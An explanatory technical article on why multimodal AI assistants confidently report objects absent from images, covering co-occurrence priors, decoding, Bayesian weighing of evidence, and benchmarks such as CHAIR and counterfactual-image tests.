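# Co-occurrence priors and confident false reports in multimodal assistants

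## How a multimodal assistant turns an image into a statement

A multimodal assistant is an AI system that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use these assistants to describe photographs, read receipts and charts, and increasingly to operate software from screenshots. An assistant occasionally reports something that isn't in the image, in the same wording it would use if it were. Often this is something that usually appears alongside what the image does show, such as a sink in a kitchen or a surfboard on a beach.

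The problem is older than today's assistants. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, gave two captioning systems a photograph of a kitchen with no sink, and both returned the caption "A kitchen with a stove and a sink". In the captions they examined, "kitchen" often came before a false "sink". They called the error object hallucination, and researchers still use that name for a false statement that an object is in an image. The term false report is broader. It means any statement presented as an observation of the input that the input does not support, including a misread total on a receipt or a button that is not on the screen. One suspected cause is a co-occurrence prior, a learned expectation that a thing is present because it often appears with the other things in view.

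A user uploads a similar photograph and types "Describe this kitchen." The photograph shows a stove, a counter with a kettle on it and a window above the counter, but no sink.

### From pixels to the decoder

Most multimodal assistants have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector converts those features into a form the language decoder can use, and the decoder writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Qwen3-VL, a family of openly released models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has this design, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail.

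The encoder works on small squares of the image called patches. In most models of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family, a patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The encoder computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every patch. Each patch can draw on all the others, so the vector for a bit of window frame also reflects the counter below it. The system then pools each block of three by three patches into one vector. The developers cap the number of vectors per image at one of five values between 70 and 1,120. With a cap of 280, the published resizing rule would shrink a 4:3 photograph to 912 by 672 pixels, which gives 2,394 patches and, after pooling, 266 vectors. The decoder receives only these vectors, so no later step can recover a detail of the counter that they don't preserve.

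In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one vector of the length the decoder uses for words. In its summary of the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image vectors go into the decoder's context like the vector of any other token. The decoder therefore receives one long sequence, with a few hundred positions from the photograph followed by a handful from "Describe this kitchen." Qwen3-VL adds a second route, feeding features from three depths of the encoder into the decoder's first three layers.

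Using a separate vision encoder is a design choice. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model doesn't have one. A single matrix multiplication converts raw image patches into input for the decoder, which has to do the visual processing itself. Researchers disagree about whether false reports start in the encoder or the decoder, and that question would have to be reworded for a model without a separate encoder.

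### From scores to words

At each step the decoder computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, write the calculation as

$$l = \mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where *v* is the image, *x* is the user's text and *y* with the subscript "<t" is everything the decoder has written so far. The photograph is one of three inputs, and the other two are words.

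The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the decoder has written "There is a" and the only continuations with logits high enough to matter are "sink" with 3, "kettle" with 2 and "plant" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

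The system then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "sink". Sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "kettle" would come up in about one run out of four. The temperature setting divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "sink" to 87%, and temperature 0 usually means greedy decoding. Beam search, which Rohrbach and colleagues used for their captions, extends several partial sentences in parallel and selects the one with the highest overall probability.

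A test that uses greedy decoding can understate or overstate how often users who get sampled answers will see a false object. A false object with a probability of 24% may never appear under greedy decoding, while one with a probability of 67% appears in every run. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests at temperature 0 to get consistent results, whereas *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026) samples at temperature 1.0 to study the spread of outputs.

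The 67% is the probability that the next token is "sink", given this image and this text, not the probability that the kitchen has a sink. An object that is in the image can get a low probability just because the decoder could have mentioned several other objects in the image first.

Once the decoder has written "sink", the word becomes part of the input for every later step. "By the window" is now a likely continuation, because image descriptions often mention sinks by windows. Rohrbach and colleagues measured this effect in a 2018 captioning system by comparing it with a version they had blocked from naming absent objects. The words after a hallucinated word differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time, and one false object sometimes led to another.

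### Where the training supplies regularities

The decoder usually begins as a text-only language model. Its developers train it to predict the next token in web pages, books and code, and to do that well it must learn which things people mention together. In an early demonstration, *Extracting Zero-shot Common Sense from Large Language Models* (2022) gave a language model the names of three objects from a room, and the model identified kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms with high accuracy. It did worse on rooms that held only tables and chairs, which appear in many kinds of room. The follow-up, *Leveraging Large (Visual) Language Models for Robot 3D Scene Understanding* (2022), ran similar trials with GPT-J, an open model trained only on text.

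Reporting a sink that isn't there requires the opposite inference, from the room to the object. Miura had two current open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, write 200 layouts for each of four room types and counted the objects in them. The frequencies tracked those in scans of real rooms, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation disappeared when the layouts were compared with the wrong room types, so the models were not just listing furniture that is common everywhere. However, Gemma 4's training included images, so the result cannot show how much of this knowledge comes from text. Han and colleagues tested the role of text more directly by training language models of up to 13 billion parameters on text alone and attaching a vision encoder afterwards. They found that the text had already given the models usable knowledge of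 the visual world, but they measured visual ability in general, not expectations about which objects a room contains.

Developers next train the model on images paired with text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order, in which developers take a pretrained vision encoder, train the connector to fit it to the language model, then tune all the parts together on instructions, and may finish with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL's developers added a long stretch of joint training between the connector training and the instruction tuning. They trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly two trillion more, a mixture of captions, documents, video, plain text and questions about images, and finally on 100 billion tokens of very long inputs.

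The decoder is still trained to predict the next token, so it can rely on expectation as well as on the image. If a training caption reads "a kitchen with a stove and a sink", the decoder can predict the last word from the image features or from the words before it, and training rewards both equally. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured how much each contributes by scoring the same captions with the real image and with a plain grey one. The system tested was small, with a 323-million-parameter decoder behind a fixed, pretrained encoder. Its average loss per token was 2.12 nats with the real image and 3.61 with the grey one, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 12% and 2.7% for the correct next token. The image helped a great deal, but the decoder was still far better than chance without it.

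In the same work, a decoder of the same size with no encoder cut its loss on document images from 2.35 to 1.52 nats over training. Replacing the image with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from modelling language. Production models do better, and Ge and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B, which also has no encoder, draws several times as much from the arrangement of such images. Still, falling training loss is weak evidence that a model is using the image.

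Some developers skip the separate stages and train one model on images and text from the start. This still leaves room for co-occurrence priors to produce false reports because, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains, such training also computes the loss only on text tokens.

The captions can also reflect expectations about what a scene contains. For Qwen3-VL, an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rewrote web captions into fuller descriptions with more objects, layout and context. These presumably give the new model much more to learn from than a three-word web caption. But if the earlier model wrongly adds a sink, that sink becomes a training target for the new model unless a filter removes it.

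In the last stages of training, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant. Qwen3-VL was first trained on about 1.2 million example conversations, a third of them text only. It then learned to imitate a stronger model on text-only data, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded its answers for following instructions and for being helpful and accurate. The model also learns regularities from the example answers. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, one purpose of the reinforcement learning was to "unlearn strong but flawed knowledge priors" that the example conversations had instilled, using tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces. Gemma 4's developers included examples of hedging and refusal, and report better factuality scores with no loss elsewhere.

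### Why a guess looks like an observation

An assistant may write "There is a sink by the window" whether or not the photograph shows a sink. If it does, the description is correct, and the image features may well have produced it. For the photograph above, the description is false, and expectation may have produced it. The decoder outputs only a sequence of tokens, and it combines the influence of the image and the surrounding words into a single logit for each candidate token before selecting one. The text also omits the probabilities of the rejected tokens, so a reader can't distinguish a "sink" selected with 95% probability from one selected with 40%.

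People who write captions are normally looking at the picture, so they write plain statements in the present tense. A decoder trained on captions learns that grammar along with the content. It can also write "there is probably a sink outside the frame", but those words, like any others, appear only where training has made them likely.

Ren and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023, a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and it answered "seven". It gave the same answer without the picture. Had the picture shown all seven dwarfs, the answer would have been right, but readers could not have known whether the image had influenced it. An honest report presents as seen only what was seen and marks the rest as inferred or unknown, so a lucky "seven" would pass an accuracy test but still fail to be honest.

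### Captions, questions and screens

Researchers study false reports in three settings. One is captioning, where the assistant decides what to mention, so a test has to find the false objects in whatever it wrote. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) found that 98% of the objects LLaVA-v1.5-7B hallucinated co-occur with objects it had named correctly. Common objects co-occur with many others, though, so the figure means little without a baseline.

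When an assistant is tested with questions, the experimenter chooses which object to ask about. If a photo shows a kitchen without a sink, "Is there a sink?" is a much more revealing test than "Is there a giraffe?" *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses co-occurrence statistics to choose the absent object most strongly associated with the scene. The models it tests are highly accurate on objects that are present and on absent objects chosen at random, but less accurate on absent objects associated with the scene.

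In the third setting, an agent reads a screen and then acts. Developers now train for this directly. Qwen3-VL's data include descriptions of interface elements and records of multi-step tasks on desktop, mobile and web, and *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) describes joint reinforcement learning on more than 30 kinds of task that span perception, reasoning and acting. Here, the counterpart of the sink might be a "Save" button that the agent reports in a dialog box that has none. The agent may act on that error without checking the screen again, whereas a person who reads a false caption can look back at the photograph.

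Published measurements lag behind the newest models, sometimes by years. *NoLan* appeared in 2026, but its main experiments use LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023. The Qwen3-VL report does include HallusionBench, a test of errors in reasoning about images, but the models it compares are all from 2025. Its largest model scored 66.7, against 65.7 for GPT-5, 63.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.4 for Claude Opus 4.1. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, from July 2026, gives vision results for exam questions, mathematics, medicine, infographics and document parsing, but has no test for hallucinated objects. The lag is partly because experimenters who want to read the logits or swap the encoder need a model with open weights, and small old ones need little computing power. Such experiments can show how a system of this design comes to report a sink that is not in a picture of a kitchen,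 but they are a poor guide to how often the best assistants of late 2026 make such errors.

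## What a co-occurrence prior is and when it misleads

In probability theory, a prior is what an observer should expect before looking at the evidence. In a co-occurrence prior, that expectation can come from the other things in view or from the kind of scene. Such expectations are mostly useful. Most kitchens have sinks, and a model that ignored this would do worse on blurry photographs of kitchens. To say when the prior misleads, we need a measure of how strongly two things go together and a rule for weighing that against what the image shows.

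### How strongly two things go together

The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose that of 1,000 captions, 50 mention a fork, 40 mention a knife and 30 mention both. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the captions, or two in 1,000. They appear together in 30, 15 times as many, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of 15, or about 3.9. A PMI of zero would mean that the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI would mean less often.

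Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images. They then had an image generator draw 200,000 of these pairs and tested a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M on the pictures. Many open assistants use CLIP's vision encoder. CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, so it recognises the same object less reliably when the object appears with something unusual for it. Rare objects don't explain the gap, because PMI adjusts for how common each word is by itself.

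The pattern also appeared in a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 design, that Qu and Xie built on such an encoder. The model answered "yes" more often as the PMI of the words in the question rose, but they measured this on questions whose correct answer was yes. The increase could therefore come from a bias towards "yes" or from better recognition of familiar combinations.

The prior is the probability that a thing is present given what else is present, which is different from PMI. In the example, 30 of the 50 fork captions mention a knife, so a fork raises the probability of a knife from 4% to 60%. A very common object can have a low PMI with everything and still be more likely to be present than an object with a high PMI. If 600 of the 1,000 captions mention a table, including 40 of the 50 with a fork, the PMI of fork and table is only about 0.4, yet the probability of a table next to a fork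 is 80%. Benchmarks that select absent objects by PMI therefore test a somewhat different expectation from those that select them by raw frequency. Captions also record pictures imperfectly, since people seldom mention the table under the fork.

### Objects and scenes

Co-occurrence can link two objects, as when a fork suggests a knife (object-object co-occurrence), or a scene and an object, as when a kitchen suggests a sink (scene-object co-occurrence). *VALOR-EVAL* (2024), a benchmark for image descriptions, extends the idea to attributes and relations under the name "associative bias". Objects and scenes are not always clearly distinct. *Who Brings the Frisbee* (2024), an analysis of false reports by two open models, classes "sky", "beach" and "road" as scene-like nouns because they usually describe the background.

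The distinction matters when experimenters try to remove the prior from a picture. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to replace one object in ordinary photographs with an unlikely one. In a picture of a person on skis, for instance, they replaced the person with a bear. They then asked models about objects absent from both versions that often accompany a person on skis, such as a snowboard. If the person had been causing false "yes" answers, accuracy should rise once the person is gone.

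It rose in all nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025, but by less than three points in seven of them. It rose by 7.1 points in InternVL2.5-8B and by 10.2 in Kimi-VL-A3B. The object-object effect may be weak in most of these models. But swapping one object also leaves most of the scene-object prior in place. The bear is still on skis in the snow, and the slope alone may be enough to suggest a snowboard.

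### Weighing an expectation against the image

Bayes' rule states how much an expectation should count. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If 80% of kitchens have a sink, the prior odds of a sink are 4 to 1. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this image if the kitchen has a sink divided by the probability of seeing it if the kitchen has none. If a sharp photograph shows the whole counter, unbroken, and such a view is 50 times as likely in a kitchen without a sink, the likelihood ratio is 1/50. The posterior odds are then 4 × 1/50 = 0.08, and the probability of a sink falls to about 7%.

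If the photograph is blurred, the same view of the counter might be only twice as likely without a sink as with one. The posterior odds of a sink are then 4 × 1/2 = 2, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%. The image is evidence against a sink in both cases, but in the blurred case it is too weak to outweigh the prior. A model that must answer yes or no will say yes, and a scoring rule that gives no credit for doubt rewards that answer.

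None of this implies that the network stores the figure 4 to 1 or multiplies anything by it. The rule describes behaviour. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, are explicit that they don't claim their models are optimal or perfectly rational, only that the Bayesian formula helps to explain what they do. They gave four small open models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma3-4B, a text passage and an image that supported different answers to a question. They damaged the passage by replacing words at random and the image by blurring it. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum, to which they added weights:

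$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here *s* is the model's log-odds for the passage's answer over the image's, and π₀ is those log-odds given the question alone. The two *e* terms are the evidence from the text and from the image, and the β terms are the weights on that evidence. A well-calibrated observer who treats the two sources as independent would give each a weight of one.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the cases where both were. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, and a rule that follows the more confident source did much worse. When they also let the weight on the prior vary, it was close to 1 for three models and between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5, which therefore gave its prior less weight than Bayes' rule would. So models do not always rely too heavily on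 their priors. However, the "prior" in this experiment is what the question suggests without the passage or the image, and Barua and colleagues did not vary the prior itself.

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) comes closer to the case of the missing sink because its pictures contradict what a model expects, such as one with an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. Vankadaru and DuTell measured how strongly eleven open models favored the answer shown in the image over the expected one. Ten of them were reliably more likely to favor the image's answer when the image was clearer and when their expectation was weaker, and the two effects added up in log-odds, as in the formula. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all current in late 2026, also favored the image's answer more often when the image was clearer.

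Clarity here means clarity at the size the model receives. In models that shrink every image to a few hundred pixels across, blurring the full-size photograph had almost no effect because shrinking removed most of the blur. The two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. They predict which way a model's answers will tend on average, but are nearly useless for a particular photograph.

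### A sound prior and an overweighted one

With the blurred kitchen, a model that answers "yes" is wrong about one time in three, even though it weighed the evidence correctly. Among many views that leave a 67% chance of a sink, about a third have no sink, and nobody with the same information could guess better. A sharper photograph would help, as would a more careful answer, such as "The kitchen probably has a sink, but the picture is too blurred to show it."

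A model can also give its prior more weight than the evidence warrants. If the model gives the sharp photograph only a quarter of its proper weight in log-odds, the factor of 50 against a sink shrinks to the fourth root of 50, about 2.7. The posterior odds are then 4/2.7, or 1.5 to 1, and the model puts the probability of a sink at 60% when it should be 7%. It therefore reports a sink that the image all but rules out. A sharper photograph would help this model little. Hedging would also be wrong, because an honest report would say that no sink is visible.

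We can't tell from a single false "sink" which fault produced it. The answer depends on how clear the image was to the model, and the vision encoder may lose detail from a photograph that looks sharp to a person. We can tell the two faults apart over many cases, because a sound prior should rarely mislead a model when the evidence reaching the decoder is strong.

### Other causes of the same error

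*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts false reports into three classes. In a co-occurrence hallucination, the model over-generalises from things that often appear together. In a similarity hallucination, it mistakes one thing for another that looks like it, such as a steel hob cover for a sink. In an uncertainty hallucination, it speculates about something the image can't settle. One of the paper's test questions for this last class is "Are the flowers on the table in the image real flowers?"

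Their benchmark, CoSimUE, starts from 500 photographs. To test co-occurrence, GPT-5 listed objects likely to accompany those in each photograph, and an image generator used the list to produce an altered version. To test similarity, the generator made small random changes. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the same question correctly for both versions, where the right answer flips from one to the other. For the uncertainty questions, six language models rated how uncertain each answer sounded, and a higher score is better. These are the results for four of the models, all from 2025:

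| Model | Co-occurrence pairs correct | Similarity pairs correct | Uncertainty score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 83.4% | 89.1% | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 75.9% | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 72.4% | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 62.6% | 70.0 |

The models rank in the same order on co-occurrence and similarity, but in a quite different order on uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on the pairs and hedged most where hedging was right. These results give some reason to treat speculation as a separate problem. They give weaker support for separating co-occurrence from similarity, because those labels describe how He and colleagues made the images, not what caused a given wrong answer. The six raters were also among the models tested.

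The odds calculation suggests why the classes overlap. Co-occurrence affects the prior, while similarity affects the likelihood ratio, which is close to one when two things look alike. Speculation occurs when the model states something as fact even though its probability is only middling.

Another of the benchmark's questions is "Is there a seagull in the image?" Suppose the photograph shows a beach with a tern far out over the water. A model that answers "yes" has mistaken a tern for a gull, which is a similarity error, but it is also a co-occurrence error because gulls are common on beaches. An experimenter could repeat the question with the bird erased, and then with the bird pasted onto plain grey. If the model reports a gull on the empty beach, the beach alone is enough to cause the error, and if it reports one on the grey background, the resemblance alone is enough. If it makes the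 mistake only when both are present, the error belongs in both classes, and counting it in only one would be arbitrary.

The wording of a question can also lead a model to report an object that isn't in the image. "What colour is the sink?" presupposes a sink, so a model that answers "white" may have inferred the sink from the question alone, rather than from the kitchen scene. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that earlier tests often put a misleading statement in the prompt, which left it unclear whether the image or the wording had caused the error. Their own questions are neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?"

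### When factual knowledge overrides the image

Vo and colleagues studied factual knowledge about familiar things, which is closely related to the co-occurrence prior. They altered pictures so that the familiar fact no longer held, giving birds three legs, mammals five legs and an Adidas shoe four stripes, and removing a piece from a chessboard. They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17% across seven kinds of picture and only 2% on animals, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar fact.

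Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it got the leg count right 95% of the time, so the models were probably not failing to see the extra leg. When the background was removed, the models' average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising the familiar subject helped to trigger the familiar answer.

The prior here is much stronger than the one for sinks, so these results alone don't prove that it is overweighted. If the odds that a chicken has two legs are 10,000 to 1, then evidence of 50 to 1 against still leaves odds of 200 to 1 in favour. An observer with only that much evidence would be right to answer "two". Proving overweighting requires showing that the pictures provide much stronger evidence than that.

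*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures in which the altered part is fully visible. People who saw each picture for a few seconds got 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. More than three quarters of the errors gave the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues also told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. A sensible observer would stop relying on the 10,000 to 1 prior after hearing that, but the models' accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points.

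When the alteration removed a part, so that a four-legged animal had three legs, the models gave the usual count in about two thirds of cases. When it added a part, they did so in 22% to 36%. An extra leg is visible in the image, but a missing leg, like a missing sink, has to be noticed by its absence.

This kind of knowledge also seems to need correcting one subject at a time. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. Gains on the other altered subjects were smaller and less consistent.

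### Tests built from exceptions

Experimenters use odd pictures because ordinary ones don't show whether a model looked or guessed. In an ordinary kitchen, it will report a sink either way. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, measured how well guessing works by replacing the images with noise and asking eight models, none newer than GPT-4.1, commonsense questions about ordinary scenes. The models still averaged about 95%.

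With the images restored, GPT-4.1 scored 86% on ordinary scenes and 60% on counterintuitive ones, using a strict measure that scores each image by the worst of six answers. People scored 96% on the counterintuitive scenes. Objects in the wrong setting, such as a boat in a bathroom, were among the easier oddities for most models. But those objects are visible in the image, so the result is little evidence of how models handle expected objects that are missing.

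The drop from 86% to 60% measures how much unexpected images hurt performance, not how often models err in ordinary use. Suppose a model reports every real sink and also reports one in 60% of the kitchens that have none. Its error rate is 60% on a benchmark of kitchens without sinks, but only 12% on ordinary kitchens if 20% of them lack a sink. The gap is far wider for three-legged birds, which people almost never photograph. A model could miscount the legs of every one and its accuracy on everyday leg counting would barely change, so the 17% accuracy that Vo and colleagues report does not mean that these models miscount five times out of six in practice.

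The unedited photographs in Xu and colleagues' test are closer to everyday conditions. When asked about objects missing from these photographs, GPT-4o correctly answered that they were absent 91% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 87% of the time. Both models probably do better in ordinary use, because Xu and colleagues chose absent objects that often accompany something in the picture.

The relevant rate depends on who is asking. Someone who wants captions for a thousand holiday photographs can use the 12% figure. A tenant who asks whether a kitchen has a sink because the listing doesn't mention one is more likely to be looking at a kitchen without one, and in those kitchens the model is wrong 60% of the time.

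## Absent objects in image captions

Most researchers who test captions for objects that aren't in the image use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### Counting absent objects

CHAIR consists of two fractions. One is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and the other is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object:

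$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}$$

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The usual test images come from MSCOCO (COCO), a public collection of photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds and wrote several captions per image. A program looks for those 80 kinds in the model's caption, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It treats an object as present if an annotator outlined it or mentioned it in a caption. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources produced false alarms. People use "table" for many things that annotators did not outline as dining tables, and they leave many visible objects out of their captions.

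Suppose a photograph shows an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl and a chair, and a model writes: "A kitchen with an oven and a sink. A bowl and a kettle stand on the counter, and there is a chair by the window." The program finds four objects from its list (oven, sink, bowl and chair). Of these, only the sink is absent from the photograph, so CHAIR_i is 1/4. If a second caption names just one object, and that object is present, CHAIR_i for the pair is 1/5 and CHAIR_s is 1/2.

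The kettle is also absent, but CHAIR doesn't penalize it because kettles aren't among the 80 kinds. CHAIR doesn't penalize leaving out the refrigerator either, so a model can improve its score by writing less, and the caption "A room" would score perfectly. CHAIR also ignores wrong colours, counts and positions. Its word matching disregards context, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to filter out "orange" because the program kept counting the colour as the fruit.

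### Errors from the image and errors from the wording

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems of the time, small recurrent networks trained on COCO captions. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions mentioned an absent object. To find out why, they built a classifier that predicted objects from the image alone and a language model that predicted the next word of a caption from the previous words alone. For each false object, they recorded the classifier's probability for the object (image consistency) and one divided by the word's rank among the language model's predictions (language consistency). One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image had no fork. The language model's top prediction for that position was "fork", while the classifier's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

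When parts of the visual machinery in one captioning system, TopDown, were removed step by step, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. Versions with few false objects tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, while those with many tended to make the same mistakes as the language model. Errors also changed during training, from resembling the language model's to resembling the classifier's. Both results suggest that a captioner relies on likely wording when it gets little information from the image.

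An error that matches the classifier's prediction can still come from a co-occurrence prior. A classifier trained on whole photographs can learn that kitchens have sinks, and then predict a sink from the cupboards. The two scores separate errors the image could have prompted from errors the wording could have prompted, and a co-occurrence prior can cause either kind.

To test the effect of co-occurrence more directly, they retrained some of the systems on a version of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and a simpler system's rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. One system's rate fell, but its object detector had already been trained on the test images. Unfamiliar pairs may also be harder to recognise, as Qu and Xie found with CLIP, so the increase may not be due entirely to the prior.

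Pretraining on millions of image-text pairs did not remove the problem. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested four families of pretrained models: OSCAR, VinVL, BLIP and OFA. Between 8.1% and 13.5% of the models' captions mentioned an absent object on COCO, and between 10.2% and 32.1% did on photographs of kinds of object that COCO lacks. They also attached different vision encoders to the same text decoder. Shrinking the image patches from 32 pixels to 16 cut the rate on COCO from 17.9% to 14.7%, and a larger encoder with 14-pixel patches lowered it to 11.6%. So the decoder isn't solely responsible, and better visual evidence reduces guessing.

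Both teams found that training models to score higher on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, often raised the rate of absent objects. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, and VinVL Base's rate on the unfamiliar photographs rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. Shown a dresser, OFA Large described its drawers before this training and added "a mirror on top of it" afterwards, though there was no mirror. Human captions of dressers presumably mention mirrors often enough for this guess to raise the average score. OFA's rate on COCO, however, fell slightly, from 8.9% to 8.1%.

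Dai and colleagues hid the object words in training captions and had the model fill them in. This cut the rate of absent objects in COCO captions from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative reduction of 17.4%. Hiding words at random reduced the rate by only 1.7%.

### Companions, uncertainty and position

By 2023, models were writing whole paragraphs about an image. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) studied such descriptions from MiniGPT-4, an open model of that year, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They reported three factors that distinguish the false objects: co-occurrence, the decoder's uncertainty and position in the text.

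Zhou and colleagues measured co-occurrence using descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. The score for a pair of objects is the number of descriptions that mention both, divided by the sum of the numbers that mention each. In the earlier example, 50 descriptions mention a fork, 40 mention a knife and 30 mention both, so the score is 30/90, or 0.33. A description's score is the sum of these pair scores over every pairing of a false object with another object in the text. Descriptions with false objects scored higher, but this is weak evidence because the formula, as printed, gives zero to any description without a false object, and the score grows with the number of objects mentioned. Zhou and colleagues also offer a theorem that less co-occurrence in the training data means fewer errors. The proof doesn't support this, because the error in its final formula falls as co-occurrence rises.

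To study the other two factors, uncertainty and position, they annotated descriptions of 200 images by hand. They measured uncertainty as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave the object word. A "sink" with a probability of 67% scores 0.40, and a "plant" with 9% scores 2.4. Most false objects had high scores. This is somewhat at odds with the first factor, since an object strongly expected alongside others should get a high probability and so a low uncertainty score. The two factors may explain partly different errors. False objects also clustered towards the end of the text.

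Zhou and colleagues then used all three factors to train LURE, a second model that corrects finished descriptions. They added objects that often appear with those already in the training descriptions, and put placeholders where an object was uncertain or came late. LURE reduced MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_s from 26.8% to 19.7% and its CHAIR_i from 7.3% to 4.9%. Without the added objects, CHAIR_s was 22.6%, but CHAIR_i was still 4.9%, so adding them had no measurable effect on the per-object rate. Leaving out position raised CHAIR_i to 5.8%, and leaving out uncertainty raised it to 5.4%.

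### How a caption feeds on itself

Position in the caption could matter because each object the decoder names raises the probability of objects that often appear with it. Even a correctly named fork makes "knife" more likely. If the decoder then writes "knife" when there isn't one, "napkin" and "plate" become more likely too.

A simpler explanation for errors in long captions is that they mention more objects. If each mention has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with three mentions contains a false object 14% of the time, and one with ten mentions 40% of the time. CHAIR_s therefore rises with length even if every mention is equally risky, but the rate of false mentions should stay flat.

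It doesn't stay flat in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides 1,500 of its captions into separate claims and counts the false objects among those mentioned at each position:

| Position of the claim | Mentioned objects that are absent |
|---|---|
| First | 4.1% |
| Second | 6.8% |
| Third | 9.7% |
| Fourth or later | 17.9% |

The error rate per mention rises fourfold, which can't be explained by longer captions having more chances for error. Some of the rise could be a selection effect. The captions average only 3.3 claims, so the last row comes from the longer ones, and cluttered photographs may produce both longer captions and more mistakes.

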